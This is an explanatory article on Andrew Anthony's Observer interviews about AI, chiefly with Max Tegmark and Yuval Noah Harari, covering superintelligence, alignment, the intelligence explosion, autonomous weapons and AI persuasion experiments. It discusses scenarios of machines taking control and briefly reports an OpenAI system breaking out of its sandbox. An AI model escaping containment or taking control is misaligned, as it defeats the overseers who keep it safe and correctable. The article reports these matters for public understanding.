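# Andrew Anthony's Observer features and interviews on AI

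## Who is Andrew Anthony, and what has he written about AI?

Andrew Anthony is a British journalist who writes long features and interviews, most of them for the London Sunday newspaper The Observer. Artificial intelligence is a small part of his work. In 2017 he interviewed the physicist Max Tegmark about machines that might outthink people, and in 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari about algorithms that might know people better than they know themselves. In 2022 he interviewed the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill about what people today owe future generations. In 2024 he reported on the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival.

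A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, so a program that only plays chess better than anyone alive does not qualify. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want, which is hard because people seldom manage to write down everything they want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an article on the university's alumni site about the philosopher Toby Ord, traces that term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as one in which either everybody dies or civilisation collapses beyond recovery, so that the whole future is lost along with the present. By that standard, a war that killed half of humanity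 would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. AI is feared as an existential risk because if people built a superintelligence and failed to align it, they might have no way to stop it.

### A general feature writer

Anthony has written for The Observer since 1993, according to Penguin's *Andrew Anthony*, a short biography from his publisher. It lists his subjects as politics, crime, sport, literature, television and popular culture, but not science or technology. He was nominated for awards as a feature writer in 2000 and as a sports writer in 2003. He has also written for The Guardian, Vogue and the Saturday Telegraph, and is the UK correspondent of the New Zealand Listener, a weekly magazine. He is married to a New Zealander, according to the magazine's page about him, NZ Herald's *Andrew Anthony*.

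Neither of Anthony's two books is about computing. *On Penalties* (2000) is about the penalty kick in football. *The Fallout: How a Guilty Liberal Lost His Innocence* (2007) is part memoir and part polemic. In it he describes the liberalism of his youth as "passive, defeatist, guilt-ridden" and explains how the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed his mind about it, though only after several years. The novelist Nick Hornby thought the book brilliantly argued. The commentator Sunny Hundal, writing in The Guardian, found it reductionist and said that few people on the left held the views it attacked. *The Fallout* is useful to readers of his AI pieces because it shows a reporter willing to argue in his own name, and against people on his own side.

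Anthony is a generalist, which affects how well he can test his interviewees' claims about AI. Alex Hern, by contrast, covered technology at The Guardian for 11 years and was its UK technology editor before he became The Economist's AI writer, according to SXSW London's *Alex Hern*. A reporter with that background meets the same companies and researchers year after year, so he remembers their earlier predictions and can ring a rival laboratory to check a claim. Anthony writes about AI through one person or institution at a time, between pieces on subjects such as crime or the Church of England. When an interviewee tells him how soon machines might overtake people, he has little background knowledge with which to judge the estimate, so readers will tend to receive it on the interviewee's authority.

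Being a generalist also has advantages. A generalist doesn't depend on AI companies for his next story, so he has less reason to keep them friendly. He asks what a newspaper reader would ask, and he notices when an answer makes sense only to people who already agree with it. Some of the story isn't technical. A university's decision to close a famous institute involves money, personalities and academic politics, and an experienced feature writer may well handle those better than someone who knows how neural networks learn. Anthony seems to be a good witness to what his subjects said and how they struck an intelligent outsider, but readers need other evidence to judge whether their technical claims are right.

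### How an interview feature works

Most of these pieces are interview features, long articles that mix quotations from the subject with the journalist's own description and argument. Unlike a transcript, an interview feature includes only a small part of a conversation that may have lasted an hour or more, arranged in whatever order makes the best article. Readers rarely learn what the journalist asked or cut.

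The MacAskill interview is a useful example because its opening moves through several voices in a few sentences. Its subject is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermism provides one of the main reasons to care about existential risk, though it is not itself a claim about AI. The reasoning is that if the future could hold vastly more people than the present, losing it would be far worse than any ordinary disaster.

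Lifeboat Foundation's *William MacAskill* reproduces a passage in which Anthony first remarks that the numbers of future people "seem incalculably abstract", a reaction most readers probably share. He then reports MacAskill's view that the numbers should command our attention anyway, and that decisions taken now may do much to determine how long the species lasts and how well its members live. Anthony attributes the claim about decisions to MacAskill with "says MacAskill" but doesn't put it in quotation marks, so the wording is Anthony's. He next cites two admirers. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman calls the publication of MacAskill's book "a monumental event", and the American neuroscientist Sam Harris says that no living philosopher has influenced his ethics more. Anthony then describes MacAskill himself, writing that people expect moral philosophers to be "whiskery sages", but this one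 is 35, disarmingly informal, and on a Zoom call from San Francisco.

Anthony expresses very little opinion of his own in the passage. He finds the numbers abstract and MacAskill engaging. The philosophy is MacAskill's, and the praise comes from Bregman and Harris. Someone skimming the passage could still easily think Anthony had endorsed longtermism, since nobody in those lines argues against it. Most such mistakes come from paraphrase. A journalist who has written "says MacAskill" once will often continue for a sentence or two without repeating it, trusting the reader to remember whose view it is. One of those sentences, quoted alone, looks like the journalist's own opinion.

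### What the book decides in advance

Anthony's piece mentions that MacAskill was on the call to promote his book *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in August 2022. Publishers Weekly had interviewed him that June in *Future People Count* (2022). He said there that he had started effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, after wondering as a graduate student how best to use his time and money.

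The headline on Anthony's article puts the number of people yet to come at 80 trillion, a figure that also appears in other interviews from the same book launch. The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations* gives the reasoning behind it. The calculation assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammalian species, and that the population stays at its present size. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, which leaves about 700,000 years, or 10,000 generations of about 70 years each. With eight billion people in each generation, that makes 80 trillion future people, or 10,000 for every person alive today. Big Issue also printed the figure, and its interview built on a thought experiment in which the reader lives every human life in turn and might find 99.5 per cent of them still to come.

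The number came from MacAskill, who used it as a vivid way to explain his book, so these journalists didn't need to copy one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog essay about the same book, cynically describes a modern book as "a ritual object used to power a media blitz". It lists eight publications and broadcasters that had featured MacAskill or his book, from the New Yorker to the BBC, and five well-known interviewers who had talked to him, including Sam Harris, whose praise also appears near the top of Anthony's article.

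The Tegmark and Harari interviews also came out of book launches, for *Life 3.0* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. In such interviews, the publisher's schedule determines the date, and the book supplies most of the topics and many of the examples. Critics appear only if the journalist includes them. A cluster of newspaper interviews about AI in one season is therefore poor evidence that anything has changed in AI, because several authors may just have had books out. Anthony still chose which points to press, which answers to print and how to describe the person giving them, and those choices show his own judgement. His feature on the Future of Humanity Institute was prompted by the institute's closure instead, which left him much freer to decide whom to ask and what the story was.

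### Headlines and standfirsts

Newspaper editors usually write the headline and the standfirst, the summary under it. They have little space and want the article read, so they cut qualifications first. Anthony's MacAskill headline, which is in quotation marks, begins "There are 80 trillion people yet to come", stating a conditional estimate as fact. In The Bookseller that number depends on two large assumptions, about how long the species lasts and how big the population stays, and Big Issue wrote only that future lives "could" number so many.

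An Observer headline can differ in emphasis from the writer's own title. Kenan Malik, another Observer writer, republishes his columns on his website under his own titles and notes the paper's headlines. Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, opens with Randal Quran Reid, a young African American man whom police in Georgia arrested on warrants for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Reid spent six days in jail. Malik describes the essay as being about the habit of blaming machines for human decisions. The Observer's headline was "Fantasy fears about AI are obscuring how we already abuse machine intelligence". That may be a fair point to draw from the column, but it emphasises a disagreement with people who fear AI, while Malik's title emphasises who bears responsibility.

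Something similar had happened five years earlier, when the column that appears on his site as *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (Malik, 2018) ran in the paper as "Worry less about the march of the robots, more about the techno panic". The title on his site is a plea for better debate, while the paper's headline is advice on what to worry about. Malik may have thought of his own titles afterwards, and two columns by someone else cannot show who wrote the headlines on Anthony's articles. They do show that the paper's headlines on AI could differ noticeably from the author's emphasis.

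The Guardian published a more extreme case in September 2020, an article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The "robot" was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. An editor's note at the bottom, which The Next Web (2020) pointed out, contradicted the headline by disclosing a good deal of human help. The paper had given GPT-3 an introduction to start from and told it how long the piece should be, what style to use and what to argue, which was that people have nothing to fear from AI.

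An alarming headline or subheading on one of Anthony's interviews shows how editors chose to promote it. To find out what Anthony thinks, readers need a statement from the body of the article that he makes in his own voice and doesn't attribute to someone else.

### The Observer, The Guardian and the 2025 sale

People often credit Anthony's pieces to The Guardian, but he wrote them for The Observer, its sister paper at the time. The Observer dates from 1791 and is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. ABC News' *Guardian Media Group in talks to sell the Observer newspaper to Tortoise* recounts that Guardian Media Group, which publishes The Guardian, bought the paper in 1993. Anthony began writing for it that year. For the next three decades, Observer articles appeared on The Guardian's website. All the pieces named here date from that period, so most readers outside Britain would have seen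 them under The Guardian's name.

In September 2024 the group said it was in talks to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a "slow news" company. James Harding, a former editor of The Times and BBC news executive, had founded Tortoise in 2019 with Matthew Barzun, a former American ambassador to Britain. Journalists across the group opposed the sale and held a 48-hour strike that December, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. Tobitt (2024) reported the signing that month in *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor*. Tortoise took over on 22 April 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Observer*.

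The Observer still has ties to Guardian Media Group. City AM's *Tortoise Media acquires Observer newspaper as deal finalised* reported that the group's owner, the Scott Trust, would hold nine per cent of Tortoise. Tortoise also agreed to pay the group for printing, distribution and marketing for five years. But the Observer now has its own editors and is building its own online presence.

It is unclear whether Anthony still writes for the Observer. The Listener's page describes him as "an Observer writer", but the page is undated. The articles at the top of it concern the abuse scandal in the Church of England and the crimes of Mohamed Al Fayed, the former owner of Harrods. Both were major news in the autumn of 2024, before the paper changed hands, so the description could easily date from then. The Observer has continued to cover AI under Tortoise. In January 2026 it published *ChatGPT's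 erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics* (Clarke, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's plans to allow adult content and on the age-estimation model meant to keep teenagers away from it.

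## How did his interview with Max Tegmark present the danger of superintelligence?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who turned to artificial intelligence in mid-career. Anthony interviewed him by telephone in September 2017, when Tegmark's book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* had just come out. The article, which New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reprinted as *Smarter than us*, opens with a scene from a few years earlier, when Tegmark stood in tears outside the Science Museum in London. An exhibition there had made him think that whenever people understood how some part of themselves worked, they built a machine that did the job better. They had already done this with muscles, and he thought that if they did it with brains, people might become "utterly obsolete".

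Tegmark had since set up the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and with money from Elon Musk. Anthony describes it as a body that researches existential risks and likens it to Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Anthony tells readers early on that *Life 3.0* mostly celebrates what superintelligence could do, so the tears at the start give a little misleading impression of the book.

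### Competence and the anthill

Tegmark tells Anthony that he worries about machines' competence. A superintelligent machine would be very good at reaching its goals, and its goals might differ from ours. He compares it to someone building a hydroelectric plant, who may have nothing against ants but will still destroy an anthill on the site. He calls the fear of machines turning conscious and evil "a red herring" and blames Hollywood for it.

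The New Zealand reprint misprints "competence" as "incompetence" in this passage. Readers can spot the error from Tegmark's next sentence, which is about how good such a machine would be at achieving its goals.

The anthill analogy shows how a machine could destroy people without hating them or feeling anything, but it doesn't show that this is likely. For that to happen, the machine would have to pursue its goals on a scale that brings it into conflict with people, and its builders would have to fail to make it care about people. The ants could not influence the engineer's goals, but people can influence the machines' goals because they will build them. Alignment research tries to use that advantage.

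On alignment, Anthony's article includes only Tegmark's remark that the machines' goals must match ours, so a reader could think that specifying those goals is enough. Tegmark was more specific in another interview that summer, with Ariel Conn of his own institute. He split the problem into getting a computer to learn our goals, adopt them and keep them as it grows smarter (Davey, 2017, in *Transcript*). Children lose interest in Lego as they grow up, and he didn't want machines to lose interest in us the same way. He also asked whose goals the machines should have, since people disagree about values.

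Tegmark still uses the ant comparison. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview he gave that October, he added that people keep horses because they find them useful or likeable, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagined robots that wanted to cover California with data centres and treated residents who resisted as an obstacle.

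### Intelligence and the three stages of life

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". The definition is broad enough to include a chess program and doesn't require consciousness. It also doesn't require the goals to be good, so a machine could become far more intelligent without becoming any kinder.

Anthony explains that computers in 2017 had only narrow intelligence, so even the best chess program would be useless against a child at noughts and crosses. He adds that computers at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, were learning by trial and error. So far they had done this only in video games and the board game Go, but he writes that it would presumably spread.

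AI is no longer confined to narrow tasks. One general-purpose language model can now write software, summarise a contract, solve mathematics problems and play noughts and crosses. Anthony was right that machine learning would spread, although much of this new range came from training on text. Tegmark also had to revise his view. Outside the museum, he had imagined that understanding the brain would come first. *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a podcast interview he gave in April 2023, reports him arguing that people can build human-level AI without working out how brains function. A model that only predicts the next word had already made considerable progress towards it.

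*Life 3.0* takes its title from a scheme that sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0 and adapt only through evolution, which shapes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can change their "software", for example by learning to read or tell jokes, but they largely keep the bodies and brains they inherit. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. Anthony writes that it would be immortal and able to spread across the universe, and asks whether it would still be life. He notes that Tegmark sees no moral difference between a mortal biological intelligence and a self-sustaining machine.

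In *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review of the book in New Left Review, Impett objects that this division between hardware and software comes from computers. The objection has some force, since learning physically changes the connections in a brain. Impett also attacks Tegmark's claim that intelligence needs no body. Impett accepts Alan Turing's result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, but argues that it doesn't settle whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Language models have since learned far more from text than Impett's argument would suggest, though progress on physical work has been slower.

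### The intelligence explosion

A machine that could redesign itself might not stay at human level for long. The mathematician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, set out this idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Impett quotes him as saying that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

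Good's argument doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows fast enough, progress slows even though each machine is a better designer than the one before.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put both sides of this into one relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. At first, nearly all the effort comes from human engineers. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", most of it comes from the system itself, so a gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next gain.

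Suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, and that a machine at level 1 is improving at a rate of one level a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, the machine improves exponentially, at two levels a year at level 2 and four levels a year at level 4. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine keeps improving at one level a year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, each level takes longer than the one before. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff likely if one happened at all, but he had to argue for low recalcitrance separately because the relation doesn't imply it.

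Anthony explains the intelligence explosion in a single sentence, writing that once computers match human general intelligence, they will improve at a growing rate, since they can devote each gain in processing power to finding further gains. This describes the feedback well enough, but it leaves out recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, which is the main reason the explosion might slow or stop. It also treats intelligence as a matter of processing capacity, although a machine could improve by finding better algorithms for the same chips. He adds that superintelligence isn't inevitable, but the doubts he reports are that computers may never match people, or that people may have altered their own biology by then. Neither is about whether a machine that has reached human level could keep improving.

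Anthony suggested that machines would match people's general intelligence in 30, 50 or perhaps 200 years. Most current estimates are shorter, but researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

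### Could preparation make any difference?

Anthony's best question follows from the idea of an intelligence explosion. He asks how much people could influence an intelligence they had created but couldn't understand, and how they could hope to confine it.

Tegmark concedes that nobody can answer this yet and turns to problems engineers could work on immediately. His example is Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015. Lubitz set the autopilot to descend and the computer carried out the command, although the technology existed to make a plane reject it and land itself at the nearest airport. Tegmark calls this "kindergarten ethic" and wants it built into machines now. He also wants governments to fund research on making computers less buggy and easier to trust.

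This is sensible, but an autopilot that refuses to hit a mountain follows a rule its designers fully understand, so the example mostly doesn't address Anthony's question about a machine that nobody understands. In the interview that Davey posted, Tegmark gave Conn a better reason for starting with the small problems. He thought it ridiculous to hope for a trustworthy superintelligence from people who couldn't build a laptop that didn't crash, and he expected work on today's systems to train the researchers needed for the harder problem. He also argued that people had always learned to manage technology from their mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after the fire, but that the first mistake with superhuman AI might be the last. So the preparation has to happen while the machines are still weak enough to correct. It is still unknown whether that preparation would work after an intelligence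 explosion.

Some basic precautions are still missing. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes a debate between Tegmark and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who is much less worried about AI. An OpenAI system had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, that summer, and they disagreed about whether this was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI systems should have only the access they need.

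### Autonomous weapons

Tegmark also warned of an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. He told Anthony that, technically, an assassination drone differs very little from one that delivers books for Amazon. A United Nations meeting that November was to consider a treaty banning such weapons, much as earlier treaties had banned biological and chemical ones. Tegmark said that the AI community supported a ban "very strongly". Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, another interview from his book tour, offers some evidence of that support, mentioning a letter in which Musk and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies had asked the UN to act.

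Nine years later there is still no treaty. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule objectors. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had already reported that the two countries, both major arms producers, looked set to object.

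The 128 members eventually agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation, a narrower outcome than the complete ban Tegmark wanted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield.

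### Jobs and technology billionaires

Tegmark expected job automation to be another big issue within a decade. He told Anthony that many leading economists blamed automation for the growing inequality that had produced Brexit and Donald Trump. He thought governments could turn it into an opportunity by redistributing some of the wealth machines create. He described two extremes to Conn, in Davey's transcript. People could have a free holiday for life if the state taxed that wealth and gave everyone a share, but there would be mass starvation if one person owned all the AI and shared nothing. He told GeekWire that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, working or not, was "a very interesting idea".

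Tegmark hoped that Britain, with its free markets and its National Health Service, would show how to share the gains from AI. Anthony doubted it, because most of the advances came from America or American companies and, he wrote, American society had never worried much about inequality. He weakened a good point by adding that authoritarian regimes in Russia and China led much AI research, since Russia, unlike China, was not a serious competitor in 2017.

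Anthony's strongest criticism concerns Google co-founder Larry Page, who Tegmark thought might turn out to be the most influential human ever. Tegmark describes both Page and Musk as thoughtful and sincerely concerned about humanity. Anthony allows that Page may be sincere but argues that a businessman's main concerns are profit and getting ahead of competitors. He concludes that far too much power lies with "unrepresentative tech billionaires". He makes this argument in his own voice and prints no reply, so readers can't tell whether he put it to Tegmark. He also doesn't connect it with Musk's funding of Tegmark's institute, which he mentions near the start. Impett is blunter, describing the AI safety movement as a circle that includes wealthy industrialists and denying that it grew naturally out of engineers' worries.

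Tegmark has since moved closer to Anthony's view, at least about companies. In the 2026 debate, he and Etzioni agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work.

### Machines in control, and new gods

Tegmark told Anthony that intelligence equals power, and that people have power over tigers because they are smarter. Advanced AI might therefore give some people great power, which they could use in ways others wouldn't like, or machines might outsmart everyone and "manage to take control". His next sentence was "That doesn't have to be a bad thing, necessarily." The Observer's headline joined those two sentences, dropped "necessarily", and presented the result as a quotation: "Machines taking control doesn't have to be a bad thing".

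The missing word makes only a small difference, but the missing context matters more. Tegmark went straight on to say that children don't mind living with more intelligent beings called mummy and daddy, whose goals are in line with theirs. His reassurance depends on alignment, a problem he had said nobody had solved, and the headline leaves out that condition.

Anthony then asked whether being looked after by superior machines would change humanity's sense of itself. Tegmark agreed that it would but thought people could cope. He said religious believers already accept that a more powerful being watches over them, and many are happy about it. He wanted people to give up the "hubristic idea" that their worth depends on being the cleverest, and to find it in relationships and experiences instead. Anthony comments that at such moments Tegmark can sound like "some trippy new-age professor". Anthony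 said modern science grew partly out of a belief that people no longer needed God, and asked whether it would be a bitter irony if it ended by inventing new gods. Tegmark laughed and said that the age of AI would call for a sense of humour.

The joke's comparison has a problem, because nobody yet has grounds to trust a superintelligence the way believers generally trust that God is good. Tegmark seems less relaxed about superintelligence now. In the October 2026 interview that InternetUA reported, he asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth after building such machines and, if not, why they should agree to give up control.

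### From a three-point plan to a prohibition

At the end of the interview, Anthony asks Tegmark what he would tell the UN meeting. Tegmark replies, "Fund AI safety research, ban lethal autonomous weapons, and expand social services", so that the wealth AI creates makes everybody well off. Anthony endorses the plan as "a firm step" towards a less worrying future. The plan is easy to endorse because two of its three points deal with weapons and inequality, which would matter even without superintelligence, and none of them would stop anyone from building it.

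Tegmark deliberately did not call for AI to be stopped. "Nobody here is talking about stopping technology," he told Anthony. Being for or against AI made as little sense to him as being for or against fire, which people love for heating their homes while still wanting to prevent arson. His line to Anthony that technology explains every way in which 2017 was better than the stone age also appears in Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*. He explained his reasons more fully to GeekWire. He saw a race between the power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it, and thought trying to slow the technology was "both unrealistic and perhaps undesirable". He believed the way to win was to speed up safety research.

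By April 2023 he had changed his mind about slowing down. According to *Summary*, he argued that public pressure could slow the competition to build AI, which he called "a suicide race". On 22 October 2025, his Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

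Tegmark could say that this is consistent with what he told Anthony. The statement targets one kind of AI, and its supporters want to keep building tools for medicine and science, so it could count as a law against arson. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But Tegmark's position did change. In 2017 he rejected even slowing technology down, and by 2025 he was asking governments to halt the most ambitious part of it.

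Tegmark also oversold the public support for it. In the press release he claims that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everybody else as on his side. The more relevant figure was the 64 per cent who thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

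The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, argues in the same press release that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Anthony had raised much the same difficulty with Tegmark in 2017, and Tegmark had treated it as a question to set aside while engineers did more urgent work. His institute now uses it as a reason not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want limits. They want laboratories to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, but their proposal would still let laboratories make their systems more intelligent.

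## What did he and Yuval Noah Harari make of algorithms that know people better than they know themselves?

Tegmark worried about machines that could outthink people at nearly everything. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told Anthony about a danger that could arrive much sooner, because a machine would only have to be good at reading people's feelings. They spoke by telephone in 2018, when Harari was promoting *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. The interview feature, *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari*, appeared in the New Zealand Listener of 8 September 2018, not in The Observer.

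The Observer had printed a shorter question-and-answer interview that August. Shawn's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2018), a thread on a philosophy forum, reproduces it. Several answers match those in the Listener almost word for word, so both articles probably draw on the same conversation. Anthony had also interviewed Harari for The Observer in March 2017, in an article that FAD Magazine republished. Most of the questions came from readers and public figures, and Anthony added a few of his own.

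Harari had been famous for only four years. Anthony opens the Listener piece with a party game in which guests fail to name who wrote *Renaissance Military Memoirs*. Harari wrote it as a specialist in medieval warfare, before *Sapiens*, his history of humankind, became an international bestseller. His next book, *Homo Deus*, imagined computers that would know people better than people know themselves. *Planet of the Apps* (2016), the Financial Times review of the book, found this future terrifying but noted that Harari offered it as a possibility, not a prophecy.

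### How authority could pass to computers

Harari told Anthony that liberalism assumes people have "privileged access" to their own feelings, thoughts and choices, and that no outsider can really understand them. Liberal societies, he argued, therefore treat feelings as the highest authority, holding that the voter knows best in politics and the customer is always right in the market.

Harari said that biotechnology can measure what happens in a body or a brain, and that information technology can find patterns in enormous numbers of measurements. Together, he thought, they had brought the world "very close" to having an external system that understands someone's feelings better than that person does.

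From this Harari concludes that authority "will probably shift from humans to computers", in a passage of the book that Anthony quotes. People might hand it over willingly because the machine's advice kept proving better than their own judgement, or the machine's owners might use it to produce the feelings on which people vote and shop. Elections would still take place, but whoever was best at manipulation would usually win.

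The last step is the weakest. Many liberals would admit that people misread their own feelings but would still let them vote, because a ruler nobody can remove may do terrible harm. That reason would hold even if a machine understood every voter perfectly.

Anthony paraphrases Harari as saying that liberalism depends on an idea of free will that is "fast becoming out of date". In the Observer version, Harari goes further and says that neuroscience shows "there is no such thing as free will". The Listener prints the same answer without that sentence. The Listener's print version, *Sounding The Alarm* (2018), has a warning in its standfirst that "our free will is at stake", which makes little sense if free will does not exist.

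Neuroscience hasn't settled whether people have free will. Many philosophers think a choice is free if it follows from a person's own reasons, even if it also has causes in the brain. In an essay for El País, *Los cerebros ‘hackeados’ votan* (2019), Harari asks readers to notice the next idea that comes into their heads and to see that they didn't freely choose it. That is true of most ideas, but people can still decide what to do with an idea once they have it. One reader on the forum asked how neuroscience was supposed to disprove free will, a question Anthony didn't raise in either of his 2018 articles. Harari didn't need to deny free will, because a company that can manipulate voters' feelings is a problem for democracy whether or not the will is free.

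### Digital dictatorship and the medical database

Harari uses "digital dictatorship" to mean, roughly, rule by whoever controls a central store of data about everyone and the computers to process it. Older police states collected plenty of information but never had enough people to read it. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his 2024 book, mentions a modern case, Iran's high-tech system for enforcing its hijab rules.

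The Listener's online headline says humanity is on "the highway to digital dictatorship". Harari had used the phrase about centralised data-processing systems, which governments could regulate, and he told Anthony that "none of this is inevitable".

Harari did think regulation would be difficult. People have thousands of years of experience with rules about land and a couple of centuries with rules about industry, he said, "but we don't know how to regulate data". Data is harder to regulate than land, partly because any number of companies can hold the same medical record at once, and partly because a person's DNA reveals something about relatives who never agreed to share it. But Harari exaggerated when he said we don't know how. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which neither he nor Anthony mentions, had taken effect that May, with extra protection for health and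 genetic data.

Anthony himself gives the article's most concrete example. He imagines a government that makes its citizens supply detailed medical data or risk losing social benefits and health coverage. Analysing the data would give the government an advanced picture of the nation's health, which it could use to improve treatment greatly or to discriminate against people with unhealthy genes. Either way, Anthony writes, individual rights as liberals have understood them "wouldn't get much of a look-in".

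It is a good example of how coercion can come with real benefits, but "either way" overlooks a difference. Researchers can mostly find out which treatments work without knowing patients' names, whereas discrimination requires knowing whose genes are whose. A law could allow the research and forbid officials to use anybody's record against them. Its protection would be limited, since a later government could repeal the law and would inherit the database.

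The example also doesn't illustrate Harari's argument very well. Doctors already use blood tests to learn things that patients can't feel, and people haven't concluded from this that doctors should make political decisions for their patients. Anthony's citizens lose their rights because the state can withhold their health care, which it could do without a machine that understands their feelings.

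### Prediction, understanding and Cambridge Analytica

In 2017 Harari told The Observer's readers that "we have absolutely no idea" how the firing of neurons creates love, anger or pain. A year later he thought machines would soon understand such feelings better than the people who had them. He could reconcile the two claims by saying that a machine can guess somebody's mood without a theory of consciousness. That is true, but "understand" would then mean little more than "predict", in the way that a supermarket can predict that ice cream will sell on a hot day without understanding what it is like to be hot.

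Good predictions may not be enough to manipulate someone. A campaign may be almost certain that a woman will vote for its opponent without knowing what would change her mind. To persuade her, it has to know how she would respond to one message compared with another.

Anthony treats Cambridge Analytica as evidence that such manipulation was already possible. The British consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Anthony writes, without attributing the point to Harari, that the controversy showed how feeding people selected news stories could nudge them "in the direction you want". But researchers dispute whether the firm's targeting changed many votes, and some of the boldest claims came from the firm itself, which was selling the service. In 59 experiments that Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published in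 2020, political advertisements had only small effects on the people who saw them.

### How much does personal data help AI persuade?

Chatbots may be more persuasive than advertisements because they can reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' agreement with the position, rated from 0 to 100, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

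The researchers also tested whether personal information made the models more persuasive. In the simplest method, they gave a model the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In others, they trained models on that material and on nine further facts about each person, such as age, gender and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. These effects are small compared with the average condition, which moved opinion by 9.4 points.

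Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But only 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, against 78 per cent under other instructions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect.

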